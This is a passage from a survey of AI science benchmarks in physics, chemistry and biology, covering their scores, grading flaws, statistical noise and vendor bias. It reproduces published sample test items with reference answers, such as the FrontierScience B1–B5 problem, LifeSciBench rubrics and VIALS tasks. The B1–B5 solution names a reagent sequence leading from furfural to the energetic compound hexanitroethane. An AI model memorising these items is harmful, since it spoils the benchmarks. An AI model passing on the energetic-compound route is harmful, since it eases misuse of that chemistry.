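| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones have probably done better. In early 2025 Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. None of these six passed 50%, even on the corrected set, though the best came within two points.

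The table also implies that about 26% of the questions in the set had errors that affected scores. Only the changed questions can produce a gain, and for five of the six models, the gain on the whole set is 26% of the gain on those questions. This share is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, but it covers every subject and doesn't include any errors left among the uncertain questions.

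The errors considerably understated the models' ability but did not change their order, which is the same in both columns. They also made the models look more overconfident. Phan and colleagues had asked each model to state its confidence, and they interpreted confident wrong answers as a sign of hallucination. On the changed questions, Zhai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because some of its confident answers had been correct but marked wrong.

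The corrected questions were easier than the rest for some models. Assuming they make up 26% of the set, GPT-5.2 scored about 52% on the corrected questions and 40% on the unchanged ones, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 43% and 24%. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly the same on both. Adversarial filtering would be expected to produce such a gap, since a question that survived because its listed answer was wrong need not be hard.

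There are two less favorable explanations. The unchanged questions seem to include the uncertain ones, some of which may still have wrong answers that lower the scores. The Alibaba team also used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new answers may lean toward the answers models tend to give. Specialists who had not seen any model's answers would have to check a sample of the corrections to find out how much this matters.

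The problems differed by subject. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 38% of the reference answers to be wrong. In chemistry, they accepted 67% of the answers, and the most common fault in the questions was garbled notation. In physics, they mostly couldn't decide whether the answers were correct.

Artificial Analysis now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests and uses a smaller set, HLE-Diamond, in its index of overall model ability. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index and has 1,000 questions, 500 testing reasoning and 500 testing knowledge of obscure facts. Unlike the original set, it is entirely free response, and a model compares each reply with the reference answer. With one attempt at each question, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points overall and 2.2 on each half.

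### FrontierScience

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers only physics, chemistry and biology but tests them at two levels. OpenAI has published 100 olympiad-style questions and 60 research questions out of more than 700. It keeps the rest private to help detect contamination, which a much higher score on the published questions would suggest.

Forty-two former olympiad medalists and national team coaches wrote the olympiad questions. Each answer is a number or formula in physics and chemistry, and a short phrase in biology. The set leans toward physics and chemistry because biology questions less often have an answer that a grader can check exactly. The paper lists physics, chemistry and astronomy olympiads among the competitions where the writers won medals, but no biology olympiad, so there is less evidence that the biology questions are at olympiad level.

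The writers had to produce new problems, though they could start from known ideas. One published sample asks for the equilibrium position of a small mass that orbits with two larger ones, on the far side of the heavier one. The answer is −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the large masses and α is the lighter one's share of their total mass. This is the standard approximation for the third Lagrange point, so a model could recall it without deriving it. The sample may not be typical, but it shows how hard it is to write original physics problems with short answers.

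Forty-five scientists, all doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers or professors, wrote the research questions, with 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question represents a part of a real research project that, by the writers' own estimate, would take a specialist at least three to five hours.

Review was stricter than for Humanity's Last Exam. At least one other specialist checked each olympiad question, and at least two checked each research question. If the writer and a reviewer could not agree, they discarded the question. Specialists then chose the published questions from over 500 olympiad and 200 research candidate questions.

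The makers also filtered the questions against OpenAI's internal models. Writers had to change an olympiad question if a model got it right, and they discarded or heavily modified research questions on which a model scored well. Wang, Lin and colleagues expect this to bias the benchmark against OpenAI's models. For example, suppose two equally good models each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, and 400 of these are the same. If the makers discard every question the first model solved, it scores 0% on the remaining 500 and the second model scores 20%.

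The actual bias is probably much smaller, because OpenAI may not have filtered questions with the same models it later tested, and writers could revise questions instead of discarding them. But the size of the bias is unknown, so a small difference between an OpenAI model and a rival on FrontierScience doesn't show which is better.

At release, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first at 25%. Wang, Lin and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 matched GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1. One possible reason is that GPT-5 was the benchmark's grader, so it graded its own answers. Another is chance, since even a large difference on 60 questions can be noise.

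More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.2's olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1% and its research score from 18% to 25%. Models did best in chemistry on both sets. Physics came second and biology last on the olympiad questions, and the order was reversed on the research questions. The research set has only 20 questions in each science, so a score near 25% has a standard error of almost 10 points, and the ranking of subjects on that set is weak evidence. The lack of a human baseline also matters most for the research questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a fair baseline might require specialists in each question's exact topic, and leave it to future work.

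## What do the benchmarks cover in chemistry?

GPQA and SciBench have almost no chemistry in common. Wang and colleagues chose only physical and quantum chemistry books for SciBench, while most of GPQA's chemistry questions are probably organic. If the 65 GPQA Diamond questions that Saldivar and Slivinski used are a random sample, about 67 of Diamond's 93 chemistry questions are organic, give or take 19, which leaves roughly 26 for all other branches, including inorganic, analytical and materials chemistry.

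Chemists' own research is spread much more evenly across the field than GPQA's chemistry questions. *ChemQuests* (2025) contains 952 question-answer pairs drawn from 155 preprints on ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review. Materials chemistry accounts for 19% of the pairs, inorganic for 17%, organic for 10% and analytical for 8%. These shares are only a rough guide to what chemists study, because a pair can count toward several branches and the set was deliberately spread across 17 of them. Even so, GPQA's proportion of organic chemistry looks very high by comparison.

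Newer sets fill some of the gap. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 732 of the 1,116 questions are labelled chemistry and 440 are labelled analytical chemistry, the most common subfield. Materials chemistry is still hard to isolate there because nearly all the materials questions also count as chemistry. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete whole scientific workflows. The best pass rate was 60% in quantum chemistry and 4% in analytical chemistry, where only one system completed any task. Average scores in analytical chemistry still reached 87.6, so the agents did most of the work but failed some part of nearly every task.

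### Three sets called ChemBench

Mirza and colleagues released ChemBench in 2024 as a general test of chemistry. Its 2,788 questions cover knowledge, reasoning, calculation and chemical intuition. The questions are multiple choice or free response, and a model marks the free-response answers. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat estimated human performance on large parts of ChemBench.

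The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists weaknesses that remained in leading models despite high overall scores, including in basic tasks, specialist knowledge and calibrated confidence. It also notes that ChemBench doesn't replace tests of whether a model can predict products, yields or synthetic routes.

Two other sets are called ChemBench, which makes quoted scores hard to interpret. *ChemLLM* (2024), a paper on a model trained for chemistry, introduced one with 4,100 multiple-choice questions in nine tasks about molecules and reactions. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) introduced a set of eight tasks, on which GPT-4 beat four other models. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this set ChemBench too. It quotes scores of 71% for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude 3.5, but it is unclear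 which of the three sets they come from.

Other chemistry-only benchmarks resemble SciBench more closely. *QCBench* (2025) consists of quantitative problems. In *ChemPro*, Baranwal and Vyas (2026) tested 40 open models on multiple-choice and numerical questions at four levels of difficulty. They marked the numerical answers both by exact match and with a tolerance.

### The B1 to B5 problem

In OpenAI's sample chemistry question for the olympiad half of FrontierScience, the solver has to give the structures of five unknown compounds, B1 to B5, from their reactions and a few facts about each, such as its formula or molar mass. Aqueous bromine turns B1 into B2, potassium nitrite turns B2 into B3, and a mixture of nitric and sulfuric acids turns B3 into B4. B4 then breaks down in solution into B5 and dinitrogen tetroxide.

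- B1 has a five-membered aromatic ring with one substituent, and it forms when acid dehydrates five-carbon sugars such as xylose. Most organic chemists would recognize furfural, C5H4O2, and its molar mass of 96.08 g/mol confirms the guess.
- B2 has the formula C4H2Br2O3, so the reaction has removed a carbon atom as well as adding two bromines. The ring has opened to give mucobromic acid, a chain with an aldehyde at one end, a carboxylic acid at the other and both bromines on the double bond between them.
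- B3 is the hardest. It is a salt with two potassium ions, one hydrogen and a molar mass of 269.27. Nitro groups (NO2) replace both bromines and the carboxylic acid group, which leaves a three-carbon aldehyde carrying three nitro groups.
- B4 has two carbons, no hydrogen and a molar mass of 300. The carbons account for 24, and the other 276 is six nitro groups at 46 each, so B4 is hexanitroethane.
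- B5 is what remains when B4 loses N2O4, which is two nitro groups. That makes it tetranitroethylene.

The question requires memory, formula arithmetic and an understanding of what each reagent does, but in different proportions for each compound. A solver can find B4 and B5 from the molar mass alone, without identifying the first three compounds. The sequence is also a known way to make hexanitroethane from furfural, so a model may remember it.

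This answer consists of five molecules, whereas answers in FrontierScience's olympiad chemistry are usually a single number or expression. Molecules are harder to mark than numbers because the same molecule can be written in several ways. The reference answer from Wang, Lin and colleagues gives furfural's chemical name and two text notations, one of which is SMILES, a way of writing a molecule as a line of characters. In SMILES, furfural can be written as `O=Cc1ccco1` or `c1cc(C=O)oc1`. But `O=Cc1ccoc1`, which differs from the first string only in the order of two letters, is a different compound with the same molar mass, whose aldehyde group is one position further around the ring. A program that compared the text with the reference would reject the correct second string and rate the incorrect third one as nearly identical.

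Software such as RDKit, a chemistry library, solves this by first converting every string to a standard form, but that doesn't solve the problem with B2. The two ends of mucobromic acid readily join to form a ring, which has the same formula and still has two neighboring bromines on a fully substituted double bond. The ring form fits every clue in the question, but its standard SMILES string differs from that of the open chain in the reference answer. A chemist would probably accept either form, but the mark would depend on whether GPT-5, the grader, treats them as equivalent.

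SciBench's 5% tolerance also has no natural equivalent for molecular structures, because a molecule with one atom out of place is a different molecule. Requiring all five structures to be correct makes the scoring even stricter. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would get the whole answer right only 59% of the time.

### Benchmarks that require structures

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduces ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry. Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings, while the non-reasoning models scored between 3% and 7%. This gap is much larger than the one on GPQA, partly because ChemIQ has no answer options to guess from.

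ChemInsight, from Ant Group, Peking University and other institutions, is smaller and harder. It has 203 free-response questions, mostly in organic chemistry, grouped into 50 bundles and worth 262 points. Hu and colleagues report that human experts earned 36.3% of the points. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, with 27.8%, and GPT-5 earned 21.5%. The newest of the ten models tested date from late 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher.

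GPT-5 earned 45% of the points on questions about how structure affects properties, but under 8% on those that asked it to generate a structure. Hu and colleagues conclude that reading and writing SMILES is the main bottleneck, because scores on the SMILES questions explain about 82% of the variation in total scores between models. That figure is less striking than it looks, since questions involving structure generation are worth 172 of the 262 points, and any category that large would account for most of the variation.

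The separate set of 50 single-step questions is better evidence of how notation affects scores. Reasoning models got about 90% of the property questions right, but the ten models got only 29% to 57% right when they had to convert a compound's common name to SMILES. Drawing software does this almost perfectly, so some of the low scores on structure questions come from trouble with notation and would rise if the models could use tools.

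ChemInsight also has a depth score, which rewards finishing a chain of linked questions. For a bundle on which a model earns S points and completes a share ω, it is

$$S_{\text{depth}} = 2S\,\sin^3\left(\frac{\pi\omega}{2}\right)$$

A model that earns all six points in a six-point bundle gets a depth score of 12, and one that earns three gets about 2. Gemini 3 Pro's overall depth score was 10.7%. Only 23 of the 50 bundles count toward depth, but Hu and colleagues divide by 524, twice the points in the whole set, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

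The marking may also be too harsh. The model that grades written explanations is instructed to give zero to any reply that introduces concepts missing from both the question and the reference answer, even if they are true. And one of the two sample bundles in the paper appears to be faulty. It asks for the products of two gold-catalyzed reactions, then for an explanation of why changing the starting material changes the product. As printed, both reactions start from the same molecule, which has a three-carbon ring, but the reference answer for the second product has a four-carbon ring. A model that took the question literally would lose the points. The error may be only in the paper, but a structure-matching program can't catch errors of this kind.

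ChemArgus, by Guo and colleagues, is a set of competition-level problems with images. Structures and prose are marked separately. A program checks structures, equations and computed values for chemical equivalence, and GPT-5.6-Sol then marks each point of the rubric. Models can earn partial credit. They are tested on each problem in three ways: answering the whole problem at once, answering one part at a time using their own earlier answers, and answering each part after seeing the correct result of the previous one.

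| Model | Input | Whole problem | Own earlier answers | Correct earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Text | 61.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Images | 53.8% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 46.5% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Images | 23.2% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Replacing a model's earlier answers with correct ones seldom raised its score much, so mistakes carried forward explain little of the lost credit. Models lost most of the credit on steps they couldn't do even from a correct starting point. Claude Opus 5's lead may be partly due to its software, since it ran in a different agent program from the other models. The grading model's own run with images scored the lowest of all 25 runs, which is at least some evidence that it didn't favor itself.

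Four of the seven models tested with both images and written descriptions scored 6.5 to 7.7 points higher on whole problems with the descriptions. The descriptions may leave out some of what the images show, though, because GLM-5.2 scored 23.5% with them and 52.0% when it could also call a separate image-reading model.

### Mechanisms, synthesis and spectra

A reaction mechanism is the sequence of steps by which bonds break and form. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) annotated more than 10,000 such steps in organic chemistry and found that models had reasonable chemical intuition but struggled to keep a long mechanism correct and consistent. FukuyamaBench, from *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026), has 319 problems from undergraduate to research level. A 30-billion-parameter model reproduced the full reference pathway for 6.9% of the problems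 in one part of the set, and for 8.3% after special training. The paper acknowledges that exact matching can reject other plausible pathways, which is the B2 problem repeated at every step.

*TSBench* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can build a three-dimensional model of a reaction's transition state, the highest-energy arrangement of atoms along the reaction path. Instead of comparing the model with a reference answer, a quantum-chemical calculation checks whether it connects the right reactants and products. This is probably the fairest marking of any mechanism test, since it accepts any structure that works. Most failed attempts were physically plausible transition states for the wrong reaction.

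Synthesis planning, or finding a route to a target molecule, has received less attention. RxnBench comes close, but its 1,525 questions on 305 published reaction schemes test whether a model can read a route that a chemist has already worked out. FukuyamaBench lists route planning as future work.

Identifying a compound from its spectra is also difficult because a chemist has to reason backwards from the signals to a structure that explains all of them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), all three models tested scored lowest in this area on questions that simulate the reasoning involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B each scored 0.31, and GPT-4o scored 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.81 on questions about the facts needed for the same task, so lack of knowledge was not its main problem.

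### Is chemistry harder than physics for models?

In early 2025, Balachandran and colleagues found reasoning models more than 25 points behind in chemistry on GPQA Diamond. In more recent comparisons, the gap is much smaller for strong models. The table also includes an older SciBench result, in which models were ahead in chemistry.

| Questions | Model | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 25% | 45% |
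| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Forecasting, multiple choice | Average of six models | 62.1% | 49.8% |
| Forecasting, multiple choice | GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Olympiads | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 86.3% |

The recent GPQA scores come from the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Interfaze, a vendor whose own model ranks first. The gap for Gemini 3 Flash is more than twice its standard error, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's is within the noise. The forecasting questions come from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). All six models in that paper did worse in chemistry, by up to 23 points, but the gap was smallest for GPT-5.4, the strongest of them.

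The olympiad averages are from *ScienceArena* (2026). The best models beat the human winner's score in the international physics and biology olympiads but were still well behind the winner on the hardest structure problems in chemistry. This pattern is not general, since models did better in chemistry than in physics on both halves of FrontierScience.

These results fit the view that the remaining difficulty lies more in structures and mechanisms than in chemistry as a whole. The forecasting study suggests instead that specialized fields are harder because they share fewer concepts with general training text, but it says this of both physics and chemistry, so this cause can't explain a gap between them.

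Training on chemical notation can improve some skills and weaken others. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) compared chemistry-trained models with their general-purpose base models. The training raised one model's accuracy at retrieving molecules written in SMILES from 0.27 to 0.72. But a model from the same family did worse than its base model at counting atoms and at estimating the properties of molecules written in other notations. A benchmark that uses only SMILES would miss these losses.

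## What do the benchmarks cover in biology?

The best-known benchmarks cover biology less than physics or chemistry. GPQA Diamond has 19 biology questions out of 198, too few for a reliable separate score, and SciBench has none. GPQA has only two subfield labels for biology, molecular biology and genetics, so a model could know nothing about ecology, neuroscience or physiology and lose no marks. Humanity's Last Exam has about 275 questions in biology and medicine, though specialists dispute many of the answers.

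Many older biology tests have also become too easy for models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluates 27 models on eight benchmarks, including GPQA's biology questions. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored twice as high as virology experts on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Newer benchmarks mostly imitate laboratory work instead of exams.

### From LAB-Bench to LABBench2

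FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, the first large set of this kind, in July 2024. Rodriques (2024) announced its 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories and argued that most science tests measured knowledge, not the ability to do research tasks. The questions covered finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, fixing laboratory protocols and manipulating DNA sequences. By 2025, models were scoring close to the maximum in some categories.

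The successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), from the company Edison Scientific, is mostly free response. It uses two methods to get definite answers to questions about laboratory work. For the protocol questions, a specialist takes a real procedure and adds an error that would clearly ruin the result, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The model sees the altered procedure and the failed result, and has to name one error that explains the failure. The other method is for questions about primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of a stretch to be copied. Many primer pairs would work, so a program simulates the copying reaction with the model's primers and checks the product.

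LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, but it counts 201 figure and table questions three times: once with the image alone, once with the whole paper, and once where the model has to find the paper itself. Without the repeats there are 1,510 tasks, and 400 of those are sequence tasks made from 20 templates with 20 variants each. Edison Scientific's leaderboard averages the scores of the benchmark's 15 parts. If the parts have equal weight, one of the 14 cloning tasks moves the overall score by about half a point, nearly 29 times as much as one of the 400 sequence tasks.

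Accuracy on LABBench2 was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Models read figures well when given the image, less well when given the full paper, and worst when they had to find the paper. Questions about specialized databases remained among the hardest even when models could use web search and code. Laurent and colleagues also found that models made mistakes copying and editing long DNA sequences, where one wrong letter makes the answer wrong. A low score on LABBench2 therefore often reflects a failure to find or handle information, and is weaker evidence of how well a model understands biology.

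### LifeSciBench

OpenAI released LifeSciBench in June 2026. It has 750 free-response tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) sorts the tasks into seven workflows: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients) and communication. Just over half come with files such as gel images, spreadsheets or raw sequencing data. Each task has its own rubric, with 25 items on average, and a reply passes if it earns 70% of the points.

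| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

There were 171 tasks that no model passed. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), it passed 57.7% of the translation tasks and about 30% of both the analysis and the design tasks. Its pass rate was 24.0% when the answer was a sequence or structure, and 14.8% when it was a number. OpenAI suggests that stricter marking of exact answers may partly explain that gap.

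The pass mark can also be too low. In one sample task, the model designs six primers to join three DNA fragments by Golden Gate cloning, in which each fragment's four-base end has to match its neighbor's. The rubric gives 6 of its 100 points for the matching bases in each primer. A reply with only one primer's matching bases wrong would score 94 and pass, but the fragment would probably not join and the experiment would fail.

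In a separate group of 453 reviewers, over 96% agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. These ratings do not measure how many rubric items are wrong. Liu and colleagues also say they compared the automatic grader's marks with those of human specialists, but they give no figures for the agreement.

OpenAI made LifeSciBench, and three of the five models in the table are its own, including the winner. Liu and colleagues disclose this and advise readers to keep it in mind. Even if no tasks leaked, the benchmark could favor OpenAI's models, because a company probably trains its models toward its own idea of good life science work. GPT-Rosalind is a model for this kind of work. Its 10-point lead over GPT-5.5 can't come from favoring OpenAI over its rivals, since both are OpenAI models, but the comparison with Gemini and Grok needs an outside test.

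### A calculation and a judgment

Some biology questions have answers as exact as any in physics, and most of them are in genetics. Suppose a healthy woman has healthy parents and a brother with cystic fibrosis. Her partner is healthy, and one in 25 healthy people in his population carries the disease gene. They have one healthy child. What is the chance that their next child will have the disease?

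Both of the woman's parents must be carriers, so she is a carrier with probability 2/3. The chance that she and her partner both are is 2/3 × 1/25 = 2/75. If they are, each child has a 1/4 chance of having the disease. One healthy child makes it slightly less likely that both are carriers:

$$P(\text{both carriers} \mid \text{healthy child}) = \frac{\frac{2}{75}\times\frac{3}{4}}{1-\frac{2}{75}\times\frac{1}{4}} = \frac{3}{149}$$

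The chance for the next child is a quarter of that, 3/596, or about 0.5%. A program could mark this answer with a 5% tolerance, which would exclude the 1/150, or 0.67%, that a solver would get if they forgot to account for the healthy child.

In one translation task from LifeSciBench, the model has to judge whether the following evidence is enough to support an antibody as a treatment. The antibody blocks PILRA, a receptor on immune cells, and people with one variant of PILRA have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. Researchers transplanted human microglia, the brain's immune cells, into mice that develop Alzheimer's-like plaques and lack a normal immune system. When they deleted PILRA from the transplanted cells, or blocked it with the antibody, the cells moved toward plaques more readily and brain inflammation fell.

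The rubric has 11 items worth 72 points, and concluding that the evidence is insufficient earns only 5 points. Six items, worth 36 points, concern what PILRA does outside the brain, which these mice can't show. A reply that missed all six and earned every other point would score 50% and fail. The rubric gives no points for other sound objections, such as that these mice don't develop the tau tangles found in patients' brains, or that people with the protective variant have it from birth, whereas patients would receive the antibody late in life.

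LifeSciBench required at least 90% agreement among specialists on tasks with no verifiable answer. That agreement makes it likely that the listed objections are correct, but not that the list is complete. In the physics question about the widening box, the words "suddenly" and "right-hand" were enough to determine the answer. Adding words to the antibody question wouldn't determine its answer, because the missing information would have to come from experiments the researchers hadn't yet done.

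GeneBench, which Liu and colleagues describe, uses only synthetic data so that a single path of analysis leads to the right number. The data therefore contain only the complications their makers thought to add. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) also presents a set of computational biology tasks that depend on judgments about noisy data.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, tests models on real laboratory decisions. In each of 20 tasks, the model gets a laboratory's records up to the point of a decision and must choose the next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory did. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%. The models interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.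 However, the laboratory's choice may not have been the best one, so a model that proposed a better experiment could lose points.

### Reading raw results

Biologists also have to read gels, plates and microscope images. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from figures in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because researchers select which images to publish. To address this, it released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks from real experiments, in November 2026 with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The model has to read the data, spot mistakes and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

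GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both are OpenAI models, so here too the company is evaluating its own models. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is at most about 5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 22.9-point gap.

OpenAI says that models still need to get better at reading images, checking controls and applying the context of an experiment. In one task, the model had to choose a bacterial colony from the results of a colony PCR, a test that copies DNA from each colony to show which ones carry the wanted piece. GPT-6 Astra told the two band patterns apart but misidentified them and chose the wrong colony. In another task, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.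 Because these mistakes partly canceled out, it made more errors than the 12% suggests. Whether such a miscount matters depends on the use. If plates from one culture hold 100 colonies on average, chance alone makes the number vary by about 10 from plate to plate.

VIALS, from the company Handshake AI, has 161 questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports an independent test from November 2026, in which each model could run code and enlarge or crop the images. Each model attempted every question three times and got credit for a question only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 questions (64%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101.

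VIALS requires three correct answers to each question, which is stricter than averaging accuracy across attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Astra scored 63% and Kimi 45%. Astra's average accuracy must be between 63% and about 75%, so its VIALS score isn't comparable with a single-attempt score on another benchmark.

Artificial Analysis divides the results into eight domains. Its five sample tasks are all biological: estimating a protein's mass from a gel, checking the controls in a cell-sorting experiment, reading a plasmid digest (DNA cut into fragments), counting the contacts in a molecular structure, and finding a shared ancestor.

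A small measurement error can lead to a wrong answer on the gel task, where the model must give the mass range of the protein at spot 22. The reference answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the faint spot at 48.7, the tip of the arrow pointing to it at 49.7 and the printed "22" at 53. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70, apparently because it measured from the label and arrow instead of the spot.

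### The branches that get little coverage

The table compares the subfield labels in GPQA and the seven domains in LifeSciBench with the branches that the European Research Council uses to organize the life sciences. Its last column lists published sample tasks from LifeSciBench and VIALS.

| Branch | GPQA label | LifeSciBench domain | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology and genetics | Yes | Yes | Joining DNA fragments |
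| Disease and treatment | No | Yes | Choosing therapies for a cervical cancer |
| Immunology | No | No | Identifying a T-cell receptor from sequencing data |
| Neuroscience | No | No | Judging a set of markers for the hippocampus |
| Physiology | No | No | None |
| Ecology and evolution | No | No | Finding a shared ancestor |

These branches may still be partly covered despite the missing labels. But the hippocampus task mainly tests knowledge of which stains can show the boundaries between cells, so a model could do well on it without knowing how the hippocampus works.

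LifeSciBench's workflows come from a survey of scientists in applied research, and all its writers had worked in industry, so ecologists had little chance to contribute. Ferdinan and colleagues suggest a broader cause, which is that fields that depend on fieldwork or laboratory work have fewer ready-made resources for building and testing models. When they count only public resources, the life sciences' average score for specialist models and benchmarks falls from 2.11 to 1.89 out of 3.

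SuperGPQA, with its 285 narrow subjects, is more likely to cover these branches, though mostly at textbook level. The International Biology Olympiad includes physiology, ecology and evolution, but its questions are for secondary-school students.

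## Which benchmarks test physics from undergraduate courses to olympiads?

GPQA Diamond has 86 physics questions, and SciBench has 291 physics problems, about half of them introductory. Six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 contain only physics, ranging from undergraduate exercises to olympiad practice material. The table lists them roughly by level. The table's 2026 scores for UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench come from Ansari and colleagues, who ran three leading models on 100 questions from each set and marked the replies against the original reference answers.

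| Benchmark | Source of problems | Size | Level | Language | Problems with figures | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Exercise books | 5,520 | Undergraduate | Chinese and English | None | 49.8% (o1-mini, 2025), 86.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| PHYSICS | Doctoral qualifying examinations | 1,034, cut from 1,297 | Graduate | English | 24% | 61.5% (DeepSeek-R1), 90.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
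| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises and examinations | 1,401 | Mixed, up to advanced | English | 39% | 13.0% (GPT-5.6-Sol, 2026) |
| PHYBench | Proposals by physics students | 500 | School to olympiad | English | None | 36.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025), 46.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| PhysReason | Past competitions | 1,200 | University entrance to olympiad | English | 81% | – |
| PhysElite | Contestants' training material | 11,586 | Olympiad | Chinese and English | All | 33.7% (Grok-4.2, 2026) |

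Both PHYSICS scores come from the 2026 revision and cover the 602 test problems without figures. DeepSeek-R1 and the first version of PHYSICS both came out in early 2025. A different dataset, with 8,284 problems in Chinese and English, is also called PHYSICS.

### Exercises from undergraduate courses

*UGPhysics* (2025) contains 5,520 problems from several undergraduate exercise books, converted to text and translated from Chinese. Some papers count 11,040 because each problem exists in both languages. The problems span 13 subjects, including relativity and semiconductor physics, which SciBench barely covers.

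The makers left out every problem with an image. They also dropped problems that ask for an estimate, a proof or an explanation, because a program can't easily check the answers. For example, they removed a question asking for the best estimate of the cosmic-ray flux at sea level. When one part of a problem relied on an earlier part, they rewrote it as a separate problem with all the information it needed, so an early mistake can't affect later answers.

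Their grader uses a program to compare each answer with the reference answer, then has GPT-4o review the answers the program rejected. The program ignores powers of ten, so that 55 ms matches 0.055 s, and strips physical constants from formulas. As a result, it also accepts 55 s when the answer is 55 ms, or an energy of ω/2 when the answer is ħω/2, and these errors never go to GPT-4o. The makers checked 100 marked answers by hand and agreed with 98, so they are probably uncommon.

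Training on mathematics helped only slightly. Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 39.5%, against 36.2% for the general model of the same size. Language made a larger difference for some models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 46% of the problems in English and 34% of the same problems in Chinese.

The best models now score almost alike on undergraduate physics problems. For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), physicists at University College London marked models' solutions by hand. They used a mark scheme and gave no credit for a correct final value that rested on faulty steps. In late 2024 GPT-4o earned 56% of the marks in electromagnetism. By early 2025 o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored close to 99% in classical and quantum mechanics, and the leading models of late 2025 were nearly perfect. The test had only 30 questions and, unlike UGPhysics,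 gave partial credit, so its scores aren't comparable with UGPhysics scores from the same period.

### Doctoral qualifying problems

Zhao and colleagues report that the usual pass mark in a qualifying examination is between 40% and 70%. Seven second- and third-year physics undergraduates prepared the problems for PHYSICS and wrote the worked solutions. For the 2026 revision, AI agents solved each problem without seeing the reference answer, then re-derived the result wherever their answer differed from the reference. They corrected a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 remaining problems (24%).

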